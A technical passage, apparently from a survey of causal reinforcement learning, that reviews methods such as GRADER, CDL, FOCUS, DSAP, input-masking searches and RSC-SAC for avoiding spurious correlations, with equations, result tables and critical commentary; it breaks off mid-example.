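Volodin and colleagues learned a causal graph but did not use it for control. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presented GRADER, a method that does both. It handled tasks in which the agent receives a goal state and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. The test goals came from a different distribution than the training goals.

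GRADER treated the graph G as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity to infer from data. Ding, Lin and colleagues asked how probable a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) is, given that it reached its goal s*. They derived a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability:

log p(τ | s*) ≥ E_q[log p(τ | G, s*)] − KL(q(G | τ) ‖ p(G))

Here q is the current estimate of the graph, p(G) is a prior belief about it, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The first term splits into the log-likelihood of the state transitions and that of the actions. Raising the bound therefore requires improving the transition model, the policy and the graph.

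The KL term acts as a sparsity penalty. If the prior gives every arrow the same probability ε, and q puts all its probability on a single graph, the term equals a constant plus log((1 − ε)/ε) for each arrow. With ε = 0.1, each arrow adds about 2.2. In practice, GRADER controlled sparsity with the threshold of an independence test.

Training repeated three steps until the model converged:

1. **Planning.** Given a goal, the agent sampled many action sequences, predicted their outcomes with the current model, and took the first action of the best sequence. It stored what happened.
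2. **Discovery.** For each possible arrow from a variable or action at one step to a variable at the next, an independence test on the stored data decided whether to keep it.
3. **Model fitting.** A separate neural network learned to predict each variable from its parents in the new graph.

A better graph was supposed to give a better model and therefore better plans. Those plans would take the agent to states it would otherwise rarely see, and data from those states would provide evidence for arrows missing from the graph.

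#### The guarantee and its conditions

Ding, Lin and colleagues prove that discovery identifies a unique graph if the agent observes the full state, the three assumptions above hold, the independence test never errs and the data cover the relevant cases. A second theorem bounds the gap between the objective that GRADER reaches, Ĵ, and the true one, J*:

|J* − Ĵ| ≤ [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · εₘ · T + log((1 − ε)/ε) · (|S| − 1)

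Here εₘ is the largest error of the transition model, T is the number of steps and |S| is the number of state variables. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, the bracket is 9,901, so even a tiny model error allows a large gap. The last term allows for up to |S| − 1 wrong arrows and does not shrink as the model improves. The proof also assumes that the best policy reaches the goal in one step, and the authors acknowledge that the bound may loosen for longer tasks. The theorem does not directly concern reward on new goals, so the main evidence for GRADER is its experiments.

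#### What the comparisons isolate

In the Unlock task, an agent fetches a key and opens a door. In Unlock-S, the key and door are always in the same row during training but can be anywhere during testing. In Unlock-I, training and test goals come from the same distribution. The table gives the mean test reward.

| Method | Difference from GRADER | Unlock-I | Unlock-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADER | None | 64.2 | 61.4 |
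| Full | Keeps every possible arrow | 63.8 | 18.3 |
| Offline | Learns the graph from a random policy's data | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| Score | Uses a trainable matrix instead of tests | 44.9 | 23.1 |
| ICIN | Learns by imitation, with the true graph supplied | 31.7 | 32.7 |

The comparison with Full isolates the effect of removing arrows, since everything else stays the same. Removing them made almost no difference when the goals matched and more than tripled the reward when they didn't. This is what one would expect if the extra arrows carried a spurious correlation. In another test on Unlock-S, with graphs between the best one and the full one, reward rose as the graph became more accurate.

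Offline isolates the effect of the data source. It did equally badly in both versions, so the same-row correlation can't be the main reason for its poor performance. A random agent rarely reaches the door with the key, so its data contain little evidence that the key matters. The resulting graph lacks arrows that the agent needs.

Score uses a different discovery method from GRADER. Its graphs were less accurate, and its results on Unlock-I varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.1. Comparing ICIN with GRADER does little to isolate the effect of the graph, because the two also learn differently. ICIN's reward held steady under the shift but was low throughout, even though it had the true graph.

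The advantage was smaller where the graph was easy to find. In Stack, a block-stacking task with a seven-node graph, Offline scored 95.4 under the shift and GRADER scored 97.6. In Crash, a traffic task, Full scored 69.8 and GRADER scored 91.5 even without a shift, so some of the benefit there must come from learning with fewer inputs rather than from avoiding a spurious correlation that fails at test time.

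### Causal dynamics learning: one test for each arrow

In the same year, Wang, Xiao and colleagues developed causal dynamics learning (CDL), which learns the causal graph as part of training the transition model. They describe a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A "dense" model predicts the angle of door A from everything, including door B and the time, so its prediction can go wrong at an hour absent from the training data. CDL aims to predict the angle of door A only from that door's current state and the robot's action.

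To the Markov condition and faithfulness, the method adds four assumptions: the agent observes the full state, every variable depends on its own previous value, no arrows run within a step or backwards in time, and the variables at the next step are independent of one another given the current state and action. Under these assumptions, a single test settles each arrow. The test asks whether variable i helps predict variable j at the next step once the action and all other current variables are known:

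CMIⁱʲ = E[ log p(sʲₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ) − log p(sʲₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ without sⁱₜ) ]

This is the conditional mutual information from the key-and-lamp example. CDL keeps the arrow if the value exceeds a threshold.

CDL needs only d models for d variables, whereas training a new model for every pair of variables would require about d². The network for variable j turns each input into a list of numbers and combines the lists by taking the largest number in each position. Setting every number in an input's list to minus infinity removes that input from the prediction, so the same network can predict from all inputs, from all but one, or from the parents of j alone.

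In a simulated chemistry task with 10 objects, CDL classified at least 99% of possible arrows correctly. In a robot task with 23 state variables, it classified 90.2% correctly, compared with 84.4% for a trainable matrix with a sparsity penalty. CDL still got about 54 of the 552 possible arrows wrong in that task. Even so, its learned model lost much less accuracy than dense models when the researchers moved irrelevant objects to new positions. On unfamiliar states, the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90% in some complex environments, while CDL's stayed close to its level on familiar states across the tests.

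CDL then uses the graph to shorten the state. It keeps every variable that the action can affect, directly or indirectly, along with every variable that influences those, and drops the rest, such as the clock. The agent learns a reward function on the shortened state and plans with it.

This rule can discard too many variables or too few. On an empty road, a traffic light is outside the car's control and has no effect on how the car moves, so CDL would discard it, although the reward for stopping depends on it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues exclude such tasks and consider them relatively uncommon. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that CDL keeps every variable the agent can control, although many tasks involve only one or two of them. A dashboard light that comes on with braking would stay in the state, and the learned reward function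 could still rely on it.

### FOCUS: discovery from fixed data

GRADER and CDL can collect more data when their graph is uncertain, but an offline agent learns only from existing records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces FOCUS, a method for this setting. In the paper's example, a car's records all come from rainy days, and a plain model learns that turning on the wipers slows the car down.

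FOCUS tests each current variable against each next-step variable with a kernel-based independence test, which can detect nonlinear relationships. It turns the results into a mask for the transition model, then trains a policy with MOPO, an existing offline algorithm that penalizes actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues show that the independence test should condition on the other variables at the current step, since these may be common causes, but not on those at the next step, since these may be common effects. In their toy driving task, FOCUS classified 99.3% of possible arrows correctly. Accuracy fell to 65% when the test conditioned on all other variables, and to 62% when a linear test replaced the kernel test.

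The effect on the agent's return depended on the data. In the driving task, FOCUS scored 68.1 against plain MOPO's −30.3 on data from random policies, and 86.2 against 46.2 on a varied mix of episodes recorded during training. On data from a single mediocre policy, it scored −58.9 against −50.1, and all the methods failed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to extreme bias in those data. Their description of the task suggests how this could happen. If a policy holds its speed v constant, the two components of velocity satisfy vₓ² + v_y² = v², so the size of one determines the size of the other. This is close to the case in which the lamp always equals the key, and an offline agent cannot intervene.

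In a pole-balancing task, however, FOCUS scored 24.9 on single-policy data against 2.5 for MOPO, so FOCUS does not always fail on narrow data. The paper also proves that, for linear models, each spurious input raises an upper bound on prediction error. The proof assumes the true graph is known, so it doesn't cover mistakes in discovering the graph.

### Causal model-based policy optimization

In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025) learn a graph of state transitions and also learn which variables determine the reward, which the transition graph doesn't show. In their example, an agent pulls a lever to open a door, and a light comes on when the door is open. The reward depends on the door, but the light predicts the reward almost as well.

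C-MBPO collects data with a random policy and uses conditional independence tests to estimate one graph for the next state and another for the reward. It then fits a set of neural networks to predict each variable from its parents in the graph. The agent trains on imagined transitions from this model, mixed at first with real ones. The method can identify all the arrows only if no unmeasured variable influences both a current variable and a next-step variable or the reward.

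Caron and colleagues compared C-MBPO with SAC, which has no transition model, and MBPO, which learns a dense one. In a simulation that represented the door and the light with one number each, all three earned rewards between 18.6 and 19.1 per episode under training conditions. With the light stuck at zero, C-MBPO earned 19.05, SAC 17.64 and MBPO 16.96. When the researchers reversed the relation between door and light, SAC fell to 9.61 and MBPO to 1.30. MBPO did worse with its dense model than SAC did with no model, because the spurious correlation entered MBPO's reward predictions and the errors compounded over imagined steps.

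The simulation has only two state variables, so discovering the causal graph was easy. A correct model also doesn't guarantee a robust policy. The light still follows the door in a correct model, so a policy that receives both as inputs could learn to read the door's position from the light. GRADER is less prone to this problem because it has no separate policy network and picks actions by planning towards a known goal.

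### When the goal object changes

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DSAP* that existing causal methods often struggle when the goal object changes, for example when an agent that learned to lift a cube has to lift a sphere. They treat the object's shape as a hidden common cause that correlates the state with the goal, and this correlation changes at test time.

Their remedy is to use the learned transition graph as an observable stand-in for the hidden cause. DSAP learns the graph with a trainable matrix and a sparsity penalty, then uses it in two places. One network combines the state with the graph to produce a shortened state, s_ab, and the policy receives both the shortened state and the graph. At each stage DSAP averages over sampled graphs, to approximate a back-door adjustment:

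P(s_ab | do(s)) = Σ_G P(s_ab | s, G) · P(G)

The table gives mean success rates in percent over 10 runs. In the first three tasks, something changes between training and testing. The remaining three are other tasks in the same robot simulator.

| Task | DSAP | GRADER | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (sphere instead of cube) | 94.6 | 88.9 | 77.6 |
| Wipe (more friction) | 96.9 | 81.6 | 62.7 |
| Stack (new shapes and colours, extra block) | 89.9 | 86.9 | 59.9 |
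| Reach | 92.8 | 83.6 | 94.8 |
| Pick | 91.8 | 65.5 | 81.3 |
| Match | 85.4 | 51.6 | 71.6 |

These results support the criticism of CDL more than the criticism of GRADER, which still succeeded in over 80% of attempts on each shifted task. DSAP's leads over GRADER on Lift and Stack are also smaller than the standard deviations, which range from about 9 to 13 points. CDL did slightly better than DSAP on Reach.

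It is less clear that DSAP works for the stated reason. Lifting a cube and lifting a sphere may have the same causal graph and differ only in the functions attached to its arrows, in which case the graph contains no information about shape and can't substitute for it. Extra friction in Wipe changes a mechanism, which is a different problem from a spurious correlation. The proof that DSAP can identify the graph also requires the agent to observe every state variable. Still, the components matter in practice. Success on Lift fell to 69.6% without the shortened state and to 77.4% with a deliberately wrong graph.

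DSAP's graph was also the most accurate of the three in the robot environment, at 93.7% compared with 89.9% for CDL and 82.3% for GRADER. In GRADER's experiments, however, the trainable matrix did worse than independence tests. Which of these two approaches works better seems to depend on the implementation and the task.

### More variables, and learning from images

With d state variables and one action, a transition graph has d(d + 1) possible arrows. The simulated driving task has 24 state variables, so its graph has 600 possible arrows. To test for an arrow between two state variables, CDL would hold 24 other quantities fixed. Combinations of so many values rarely recur, so the data needed can rise steeply. CDL used 1.8 million transitions to reach 90.2% accuracy with 23 variables. Ding, Lin and colleagues say GRADER's main limitation is that it scales poorly with the number of nodes.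 Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that DSAP scaled better than the methods it was compared with in chemistry tasks with 7, 12 and 17 nodes, but a realistic street scene could contain far more.

Images are harder to handle because pixels make poor causal variables. When a car moves, thousands of pixels change together, which violates CDL's assumption that next-step variables are independent given the current state and action. Wang, Xiao and colleagues left images to future work, and GRADER's experiments gave the agent the true state directly.

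Later methods learn the variables as well. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) splits each image into objects and predicts how they interact. Its agent learned faster and scored higher than earlier ones on benchmarks with many objects. GRADER assumed one graph for all time steps, whereas *Causal Process Models* (2025) builds a new interaction graph at each step, which suits objects that affect each other only on contact. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) encodes high-dimensional observations as graph nodes and reports better control when actions take effect after random delays.

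Higher returns on such benchmarks don't show that the learned nodes match real causes or that the edges between them are causal. If an encoder puts daylight and traffic density into the same node, changing the edges can't separate them.

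## Restricting the policy to causally relevant inputs

Even with a correct transition model, a policy in the lever-and-door task can learn to act on the light. A mask prevents this by removing the light from the policy's inputs.

### From a graph to a mask

Given a transition graph that includes the reward, a designer can work backwards:

1. Keep every state variable with an arrow into the reward.
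2. Keep every variable with an arrow into the next value of a variable already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing. Variables on the list get a one in the mask, and the rest get a zero.

For the car, traffic density affects the reward, so the rule keeps it. Because the rule starts from the reward, it also keeps a traffic light that the car must obey but can't control. Causal dynamics learning would discard that light. Brightness has no arrow into the reward or into anything on the list, so its entry is zero.

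The policy then becomes π(a | m ⊙ s), where ⊙ multiplies the mask m and the state s entry by entry. Two states that differ only in brightness now give the policy the same input, so it must assign each action the same probability in both, whatever weights the network learns. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues contrast such a mask with a training penalty on using the suspect variable, which discourages the shortcut but doesn't rule it out.

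The guarantee covers only the masked variable. If the car's other inputs include oncoming headlights, the policy can still infer that it is night. Masking also can't help with a composition correlation, where the policy needs both variables. And it can discard useful information. If nobody recorded the hour, brightness helps predict how traffic will develop, but the masked policy can't use it.

A designer can also get the mask wrong by hiding a variable that matters or by leaving in a spurious one. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) gives a simple example of the first error. A variable X equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its action matches X and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that sees X receives 1 every time. An agent that doesn't see X can do no better than always choosing the more likely value, which gives an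 average reward of max(p, 1 − p), or ½ when p is ½. The designer can see this loss during training. Leaving in a spurious variable, however, doesn't lower the training return and may even raise it, so the designer gets no warning until the correlation breaks.

### Searching for a mask when the graph is unknown

De Haan and colleagues looked for masks that would stop an imitation policy from relying on inputs such as the dashboard light. To reproduce the problem under controlled conditions, they added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks. The two control tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out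 expert data, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation error and the reward.

The demonstrations alone were not enough to identify the right mask. The standard test checks whether an input still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, and the irrelevant input added 0.027. The real causes scored low because the previous state and action already determine them. This violates faithfulness, so the test would wrongly delete their arrows from the causal graph. De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions.

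With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible masks, too many to train a policy for each. The researchers trained one network to cover them all. For each training example they drew a mask G at random, with every mask equally likely, and fitted

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

to the expert's action. The network receives the mask as well as the masked inputs, so it can tell a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero.

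They then searched for the mask whose policy worked best:

1. Draw a mask with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w holds one weight per input and starts at zero.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the return.
3. Fit a linear function of the mask to all the returns so far, and use its slopes as the new w.
4. After enough episodes, keep the inputs with positive weights.

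A second version scores the masks using the expert's answers instead of returns. It runs a mixture of the masked policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. Each mask's score then depends on how well its policy matches the answers.

Searching over input masks by return can reject a spurious input only if its correlation breaks during the search. A mask that keeps only the dashboard light earns a low return, because a car that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. On the car's usual roads, the search would not reject the brightness rule, which earns exactly as much there as the traffic rule.

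### A mask search worked by hand

Suppose a braking policy has two possible inputs, the pedestrian ahead and the dashboard light, and the four masks earn these invented returns:

| Inputs | Return | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 25 |
| Pedestrian only | 90 | 75 |
| Light only | 20 | 5 |
| Both | 40 | 55 |

If the search tries each mask equally often, an input's weight is the average return with it minus the average return without it. The pedestrian's weight is (90 + 40)/2 − (10 + 20)/2 = +50, and the light's is (20 + 40)/2 − (10 + 90)/2 = −20, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. Each return predicted by the fit is off by 15, but the best mask still ranks first.

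A linear fit is useful because it needs few numbers. Hopper has 14 inputs, so a linear function has 15 coefficients, while a full table would need 16,384 returns.

The fit can mislead when the value of one input depends on another. Suppose the inputs are the distance to the pedestrian and the car's own speed, and the returns are 40 with neither, 80 with distance only, 10 with speed only and 100 with both. The weights are +65 for distance and −5 for speed. The search would drop speed because using it alone lowers the return from 40 to 10, even though the best policy uses both inputs. The actual procedure partly protects against this by drawing promising masks more often. After a while, most of its masks include distance, so the weight on speed depends mainly on the difference between 100 and 80 and can turn positive.

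### How many trials the search needed

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by return found the true mask, and within tens of episodes it performed nearly as well as policies that never received the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to behave like the expert, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

The search by expert query also found the true mask on both tasks, using 20 queries in one MountainCar experiment. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly queries the expert about states the learner has reached, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper for similar rewards. But the search by expert query closed only part of the gap in reward, and it didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

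Most of the benefit came from searching for a mask rather than from training the network under random masks. With every input switched on, the same network improved results on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but it did clearly worse than the search on MountainCar and Hopper and brought no improvement on Pong or Enduro.

Masking single pixels in the games would be pointless, so an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, first reduced each frame to 30 or 50 numbers. The search matched the uncontaminated policy on Pong and UpNDown when that policy also used compressed frames. In Pong, the researchers then replaced the masked numbers with random values and rebuilt the frames. The digit in the corner changed but the ball and paddles stayed the same, so the mask had separated them correctly.

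This works only if each input describes one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation, so that each contained some of the previous action, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the search by return and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They had also added the irrelevant input to all five tasks themselves, and acknowledge that they validated the method only in simple synthetic settings.

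### Finding a mask from random starting states

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, found masks without measuring returns or asking the expert extra questions. They only had to choose how each demonstration began:

1. Start each demonstration in a random state and record what the expert does.
2. For each component of the first observation, look for a state variable that is statistically dependent on that component and also on one of the expert's next few actions.
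3. If no state variable passes both tests, mask the component.

The starting state matters because later in an episode almost all variables are correlated through their shared past. At the first step, the only shared cause is the randomness that set up the episode, and assigning the state independently removes that influence. When a car starts in a random situation, its dashboard light is not yet correlated with the pedestrians on the road, so the procedure masks the light.

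Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the procedure never masks a real cause of the expert's actions. They assume that the causal graph is the same at every step and that the expert uses only observations that reflect the underlying state. The procedure is not guaranteed to mask every input that the expert ignores. For example, a pedestrian's shadow and the expert's braking both depend on where the pedestrian is, so the shadow would stay in the inputs even if the expert never looked at it.

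The researchers tested the method on Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm, and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. A coloured mark in each image showed the expert's last action. The masked policies did much better than ordinary imitation and approached the performance of policies for which the researchers had covered the mark by hand. A gap remained on Reacher, probably because the autoencoder didn't fully separate the mark from the arm. The statistical tests take only a few milliseconds each for 1,000 demonstrations. Getting the underlying state variables that the method requires is harder, because they are available in a simulator but not on a real street.

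### Masking the image features of a robot

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies de Haan and colleagues' search to a much larger policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT). ACT takes a camera image and predicts the robot's next 100 movements at once. The modified version, Causal-ACT, uses an image network to extract features and masks them before they reach the transformer.

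In the simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and hands it to the other arm. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places. With those cubes present, ACT completed 89% of transfers and Causal-ACT 96%. The table gives the share of transfers completed after the researchers removed the six cubes, averaged over three training runs with 50 attempts each.

| Policy | Transfers completed |
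|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Causal-ACT | 82% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with every feature switched on | 2% |
| ACT trained with one to six varied distractors | 91% |

When objects unrelated to the task were removed, ACT lost about three quarters of its successes, while Causal-ACT lost far less. A random mask doubled ACT's success rate, so some of Causal-ACT's gain came from training under masks. The search accounts for the further rise from 48% to 82%.

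The 2% result occurs because a mask that keeps every feature is very different from the masks the transformer was trained on. The image network produces 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, and training switched each one on or off with equal probability, so nearly every training mask kept within a few hundred of 76,800 features. With only a handful of inputs, as in MountainCar, the full mask comes up regularly in training.

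The search probably did not identify which features were causes. It ran for 50 iterations, and infinitely many sets of 153,600 weights fit 50 returns perfectly. It found a mask that worked, which is a weaker result. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the six cubes were present during the search. If they were, a mask that kept the cubes' features would have lost little, since plain ACT already did well with the cubes present. If they weren't, the search had access to the test conditions, which plain ACT did not.

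Chen and colleagues also argue that disentangled features, which each describe one thing, aren't necessary. They prove that the function from the action's direct causes to the action is well defined even when the inputs influence one another. But a single feature may respond to both the red cube and a distractor, and a mask can only keep or drop the whole feature. The proof doesn't solve this problem, which had already appeared with the rotated MountainCar inputs.

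The last row of the table shows the main alternative to masking, which is to vary the number, position and colour of the distractors in the demonstrations. This did slightly better than Causal-ACT, but it required new demonstrations and a correct guess about what would change. When the varied scenes always contained six distractors, the rate was only 34%.

### What a correct mask is worth

In these experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of masking from the quality of the mask. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues removed uncertainty about mask quality by supplying the mask themselves. They added eight inputs to CartPole's original four, which describe the cart and pole. The added inputs encoded the best action during training but were noise during testing. Ordinary PPO received all 12 inputs, while the masked version, CausalPPO, received only the original four.

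| Version of CartPole | PPO, training | PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Pole twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

PPO lost at least 95% of its return in every version, while CausalPPO lost none. CausalPPO's result was almost guaranteed because its inputs hadn't changed. The experiment measures how much return a correct mask can preserve when the shortcut is strong, but it gives no evidence that anyone could have found the mask.

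With the heavy pole, CausalPPO scored 346 in training and PPO scored 490, because PPO could use a shortcut that made a hard task easier. A developer who chose between them by training return would have picked PPO, which scored 14 in the test. Most developers would not have known in advance which eight inputs to distrust.

### When the smallest sufficient state learns worse

If irrelevant inputs are dangerous, it seems sensible to give the policy as few inputs as possible. Xu and colleagues worked out the fewest inputs a graph allows, including for tasks in which past readings matter. They call a state valid if it has the Markov property and the best action given that state is also the best action given the full history.

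Their procedure builds the state backwards from the end of the episode. At each step t it collects:

- the direct causes of the reward at t;
- any earlier reading that the state at t + 1 still needs;
- the causes, from step t or before, of every new reading in the state at t + 1. If a new reading has a cause within its own step, the procedure traces that cause back to step t or earlier too.

Suppose the car's reward depends on traffic density, and density depends on its own previous value and on what a distant traffic light showed two steps earlier. The state then has to contain the current density and the light's current and previous colours, but not brightness. The current colour is included because it will affect density two steps later, so it has to be carried into the next state.

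Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting state is minimal, meaning that removing any variable makes it fail in at least one environment that fits the graph. The proof assumes that the graph is correct and has no hidden common causes. There can be more than one minimal state. For example, if the agent observes both X and 1 − X, the state can include either one.

A minimal state derived from the true causal graph can perform worse than the usual shortcut of feeding the network everything from a fixed window of recent steps, even though the minimal state includes everything an optimal policy needs. In tests on random graphs with 10 variables per step, effects could reach back 5 or 10 steps and episodes lasted 25 or 30. The minimal state did worse than the window in three of the four combinations of reach and episode length.

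Their explanation is that a network trained on so few inputs fits its early experience too closely and then adapts poorly to later data. Redundant inputs can make the value function easier to learn. The gap between training and test error changed in the direction this explanation predicts, but this is fairly indirect evidence.

The proposed remedy, Multi-Order State Exposure (MOSE), starts with the whole window and learns which readings to switch off. A variant, Causal MOSE, always keeps the minimal state and has the network select only which other readings to add. In the linear tasks, MOSE beat both the whole window and the minimal state alone, and Causal MOSE beat MOSE throughout 500,000 episodes of training. Causal MOSE also makes an extra training update on the causal variables alone, so its lead over MOSE doesn't come purely from keeping those inputs. In the nonlinear tasks, the differences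 were small.

These experiments measured how efficiently an agent learns, and no correlation broke between training and testing, which limits what we can conclude from them about masks. MOSE keeps an input if it helps estimate value during training, as a good shortcut does. Given the 12 inputs of the modified CartPole, MOSE would probably keep the eight shortcuts, and so would Causal MOSE, which protects the causal variables but doesn't exclude any others. A designer who expects conditions to change could exclude brightness entirely and let the network choose among past readings of density and the traffic light. This would provide redundancy without the suspect variable, though Xu and colleagues did not test it.

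### Ignoring a variable only in some states

A mask treats a variable the same way in every state, which is too crude for tasks like Gajcin and Dusparic's traffic game, where the car ahead matters only in some states. To measure how often this limitation matters, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, tried to shrink standard benchmark models by removing every variable with no bearing on a chosen property, such as the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They could remove nothing in 38% of the benchmarks, because every variable mattered in at least one state.

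Their alternative works with conditions on values. In their running example, a taxi on a grid has to carry a passenger without letting its battery run out. Its state consists of two coordinates, the battery level and whether the passenger is aboard. The method has four steps:

1. Solve the model to find each state's probability of satisfying the property, and mark the states that do well.
2. Find the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee a state is among them. For the taxi, one such set is a battery level of at least 1 and both coordinates at least 2, which places it at the charging station.
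3. Merge all states that meet the same sets of conditions.
4. Find the best policy for the smaller model and apply it to the original.

Schmidt and colleagues call these sets causes, but they use the word differently, to mean minimal conditions that guarantee an outcome. Their method doesn't involve a structural causal model.

Merging too many states harms the policy. A one-shot version of the method kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. An iterative version, which repeats the analysis for states further and further from the goal, produced larger models and better policies, but its policies were good on only 5 of the 14 benchmarks. The method worked best where whole variables, or large parts of their range, were irrelevant to the property.

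The quality of the policy also depends on how states are merged. Averaging the behavior of the merged states takes little computation and often works, but it can produce arbitrarily bad policies. Schmidt and colleagues got better results by assuming that an opponent chooses which of the merged states the agent is really in. Their method also gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the original model's true value.

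The first step requires an exact solution of the full model, and finding the conditions sometimes took longer than a 12-hour limit. The exact solution already gives the best policy for that model, so the hope is to find conditions on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. When the researchers did this, the larger models shrank to less than 20% of their original size. Some of the resulting policies were close to optimal, but others were the worst possible.

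## Training on states in which the correlation is broken

If a cube and a plate are always on the same side of the table during training, a robot learning to stack the cube on the plate may come to rely on that correlation. Masking either object's position can't fix this, because the robot needs both positions to do the task. The developer can instead keep both as inputs and train the robot on scenes in which the cube's side doesn't predict the plate's.

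Suppose the cube and the plate are both on the left in half the training scenes and both on the right in the other half. A robot that always looks for the plate on the cube's side succeeds every time. If all four combinations of positions occur equally often, that robot fails in half the scenes, so a robot that checks where the plate is earns more reward in training. Composition correlations need this kind of change to the training scenes, but it also works for distraction correlations.

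In a simulator, the designer can place the objects independently of one another, a technique called domain randomization. Ding and colleagues liken it to a randomized controlled trial, but note that in the real world one usually can't set the state of the environment at random. They instead generate the missing combinations from experience the agent collected while the correlation still held.

### A decision process with a hidden cause

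Ding and colleagues call their model of a hidden common cause a state-confounded Markov decision process. At each step t, the environment draws the hidden cause cₜ from a distribution Pᶜₜ, then draws each variable i of the next state given the current state, the action and cₜ:

sⁱₜ₊₁ ~ Pⁱₜ(· | sₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

The reward depends on the state and action, but not directly on cₜ. The robust version of the model also allows the distribution of the hidden cause to change. The best policy is the one with the highest return under the worst distribution in a set U^σ, which contains every distribution within a distance σ of the training one:

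π* = arg max_π min over P in U^σ(Pᶜ) of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

When the hidden cause has two values and distance is measured by total variation (a common choice), σ is the largest allowed change in the probability of either value. If special events never filled the streets during training, σ = 0.3 means the policy has to do well even if they occur 30% of the time.

Ordinary robust reinforcement learning also trains for the worst case, but it varies the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) directly, usually by the same amount in every direction. A small allowed change may not cover a dark, crowded road, while a large one also covers transitions that no hidden cause could produce, and guarding against those makes the policy too cautious.

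### How much ordinary robust training can lose

Ding and colleagues prove that in some tasks with T steps, the ordinary robust policy's return is at least T/8 lower than the state-confounded policy's under the worst distribution of the hidden cause. Each step's reward is at most 1, so T/8 is an eighth of the highest possible return.

Their proof uses a small game in which the state is a pair of binary numbers. The agent starts at [0, 0] and earns a reward of 1 for that step. The hidden cause then sets the first number and the agent's action sets the second. Both numbers stay fixed for the remaining T − 1 steps, and the agent earns 1 per step if they match and 0 if they don't. In training the hidden cause is always 0, so action 0 earns a total of T.

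Ordinary robust training still favours action 0, except at the largest possible radius, where the two actions tie. It considers the worst outcome of each action separately, so it misses the fact that a change in the hidden cause would hurt action 0 and help action 1. The state-confounded policy chooses between the actions at random with equal probability. It matches the hidden cause half the time whatever happens, for an expected return of 1 + (T − 1)/2. If the hidden cause becomes 1 with probability σ, always choosing action 0 earns 1 + (T − 1)(1 − σ). The difference is

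(T − 1)(σ − ½).

With T = 100 and σ = 0.75, the returns are 50.5 and 25.75, a gap of 24.75 compared with a bound of 12.5.

The theorem is stated for every σ above ½, but the last step of the proof uses a shift of ¾. At σ = 0.51, the gap in this game is only 0.99 over 100 steps. The theorem also shows only that such tasks exist, not how common they are. In this game, the robust policy does worse under training conditions, where the random policy earns 50.5 and action 0 earns 100.

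### RSC-SAC step by step

In practice, neither the hidden cause nor its effects are known, so nobody can compute the true worst case. Ding and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called RSC-SAC, which adds altered experience to the training of SAC:

1. The agent acts and stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. It draws a batch of stored transitions and selects a share β of them at random.
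3. In each selected transition, it picks one state variable at random and copies in that variable's value from another state in the batch.
4. A learned model predicts the reward and next state that would follow from the altered state and the recorded action. A trainable adjacency matrix limits which inputs each prediction can use.
5. The predictions replace the recorded outcome, and SAC trains on the mixture of altered and unaltered transitions. The model and its graph continue to train as well, with a sparsity penalty on the arrows.

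To alter variable i of state s, step 3 uses the state k with the highest value of

(sⁱ − sₖⁱ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sʲ − sₖʲ)².

The rule looks for a state that differs a lot in the chosen variable and little in the others. For an invented example, let the current road have brightness 0.9, traffic density 0.8 and speed 0.5, and let brightness be the variable to change. There are two candidates:

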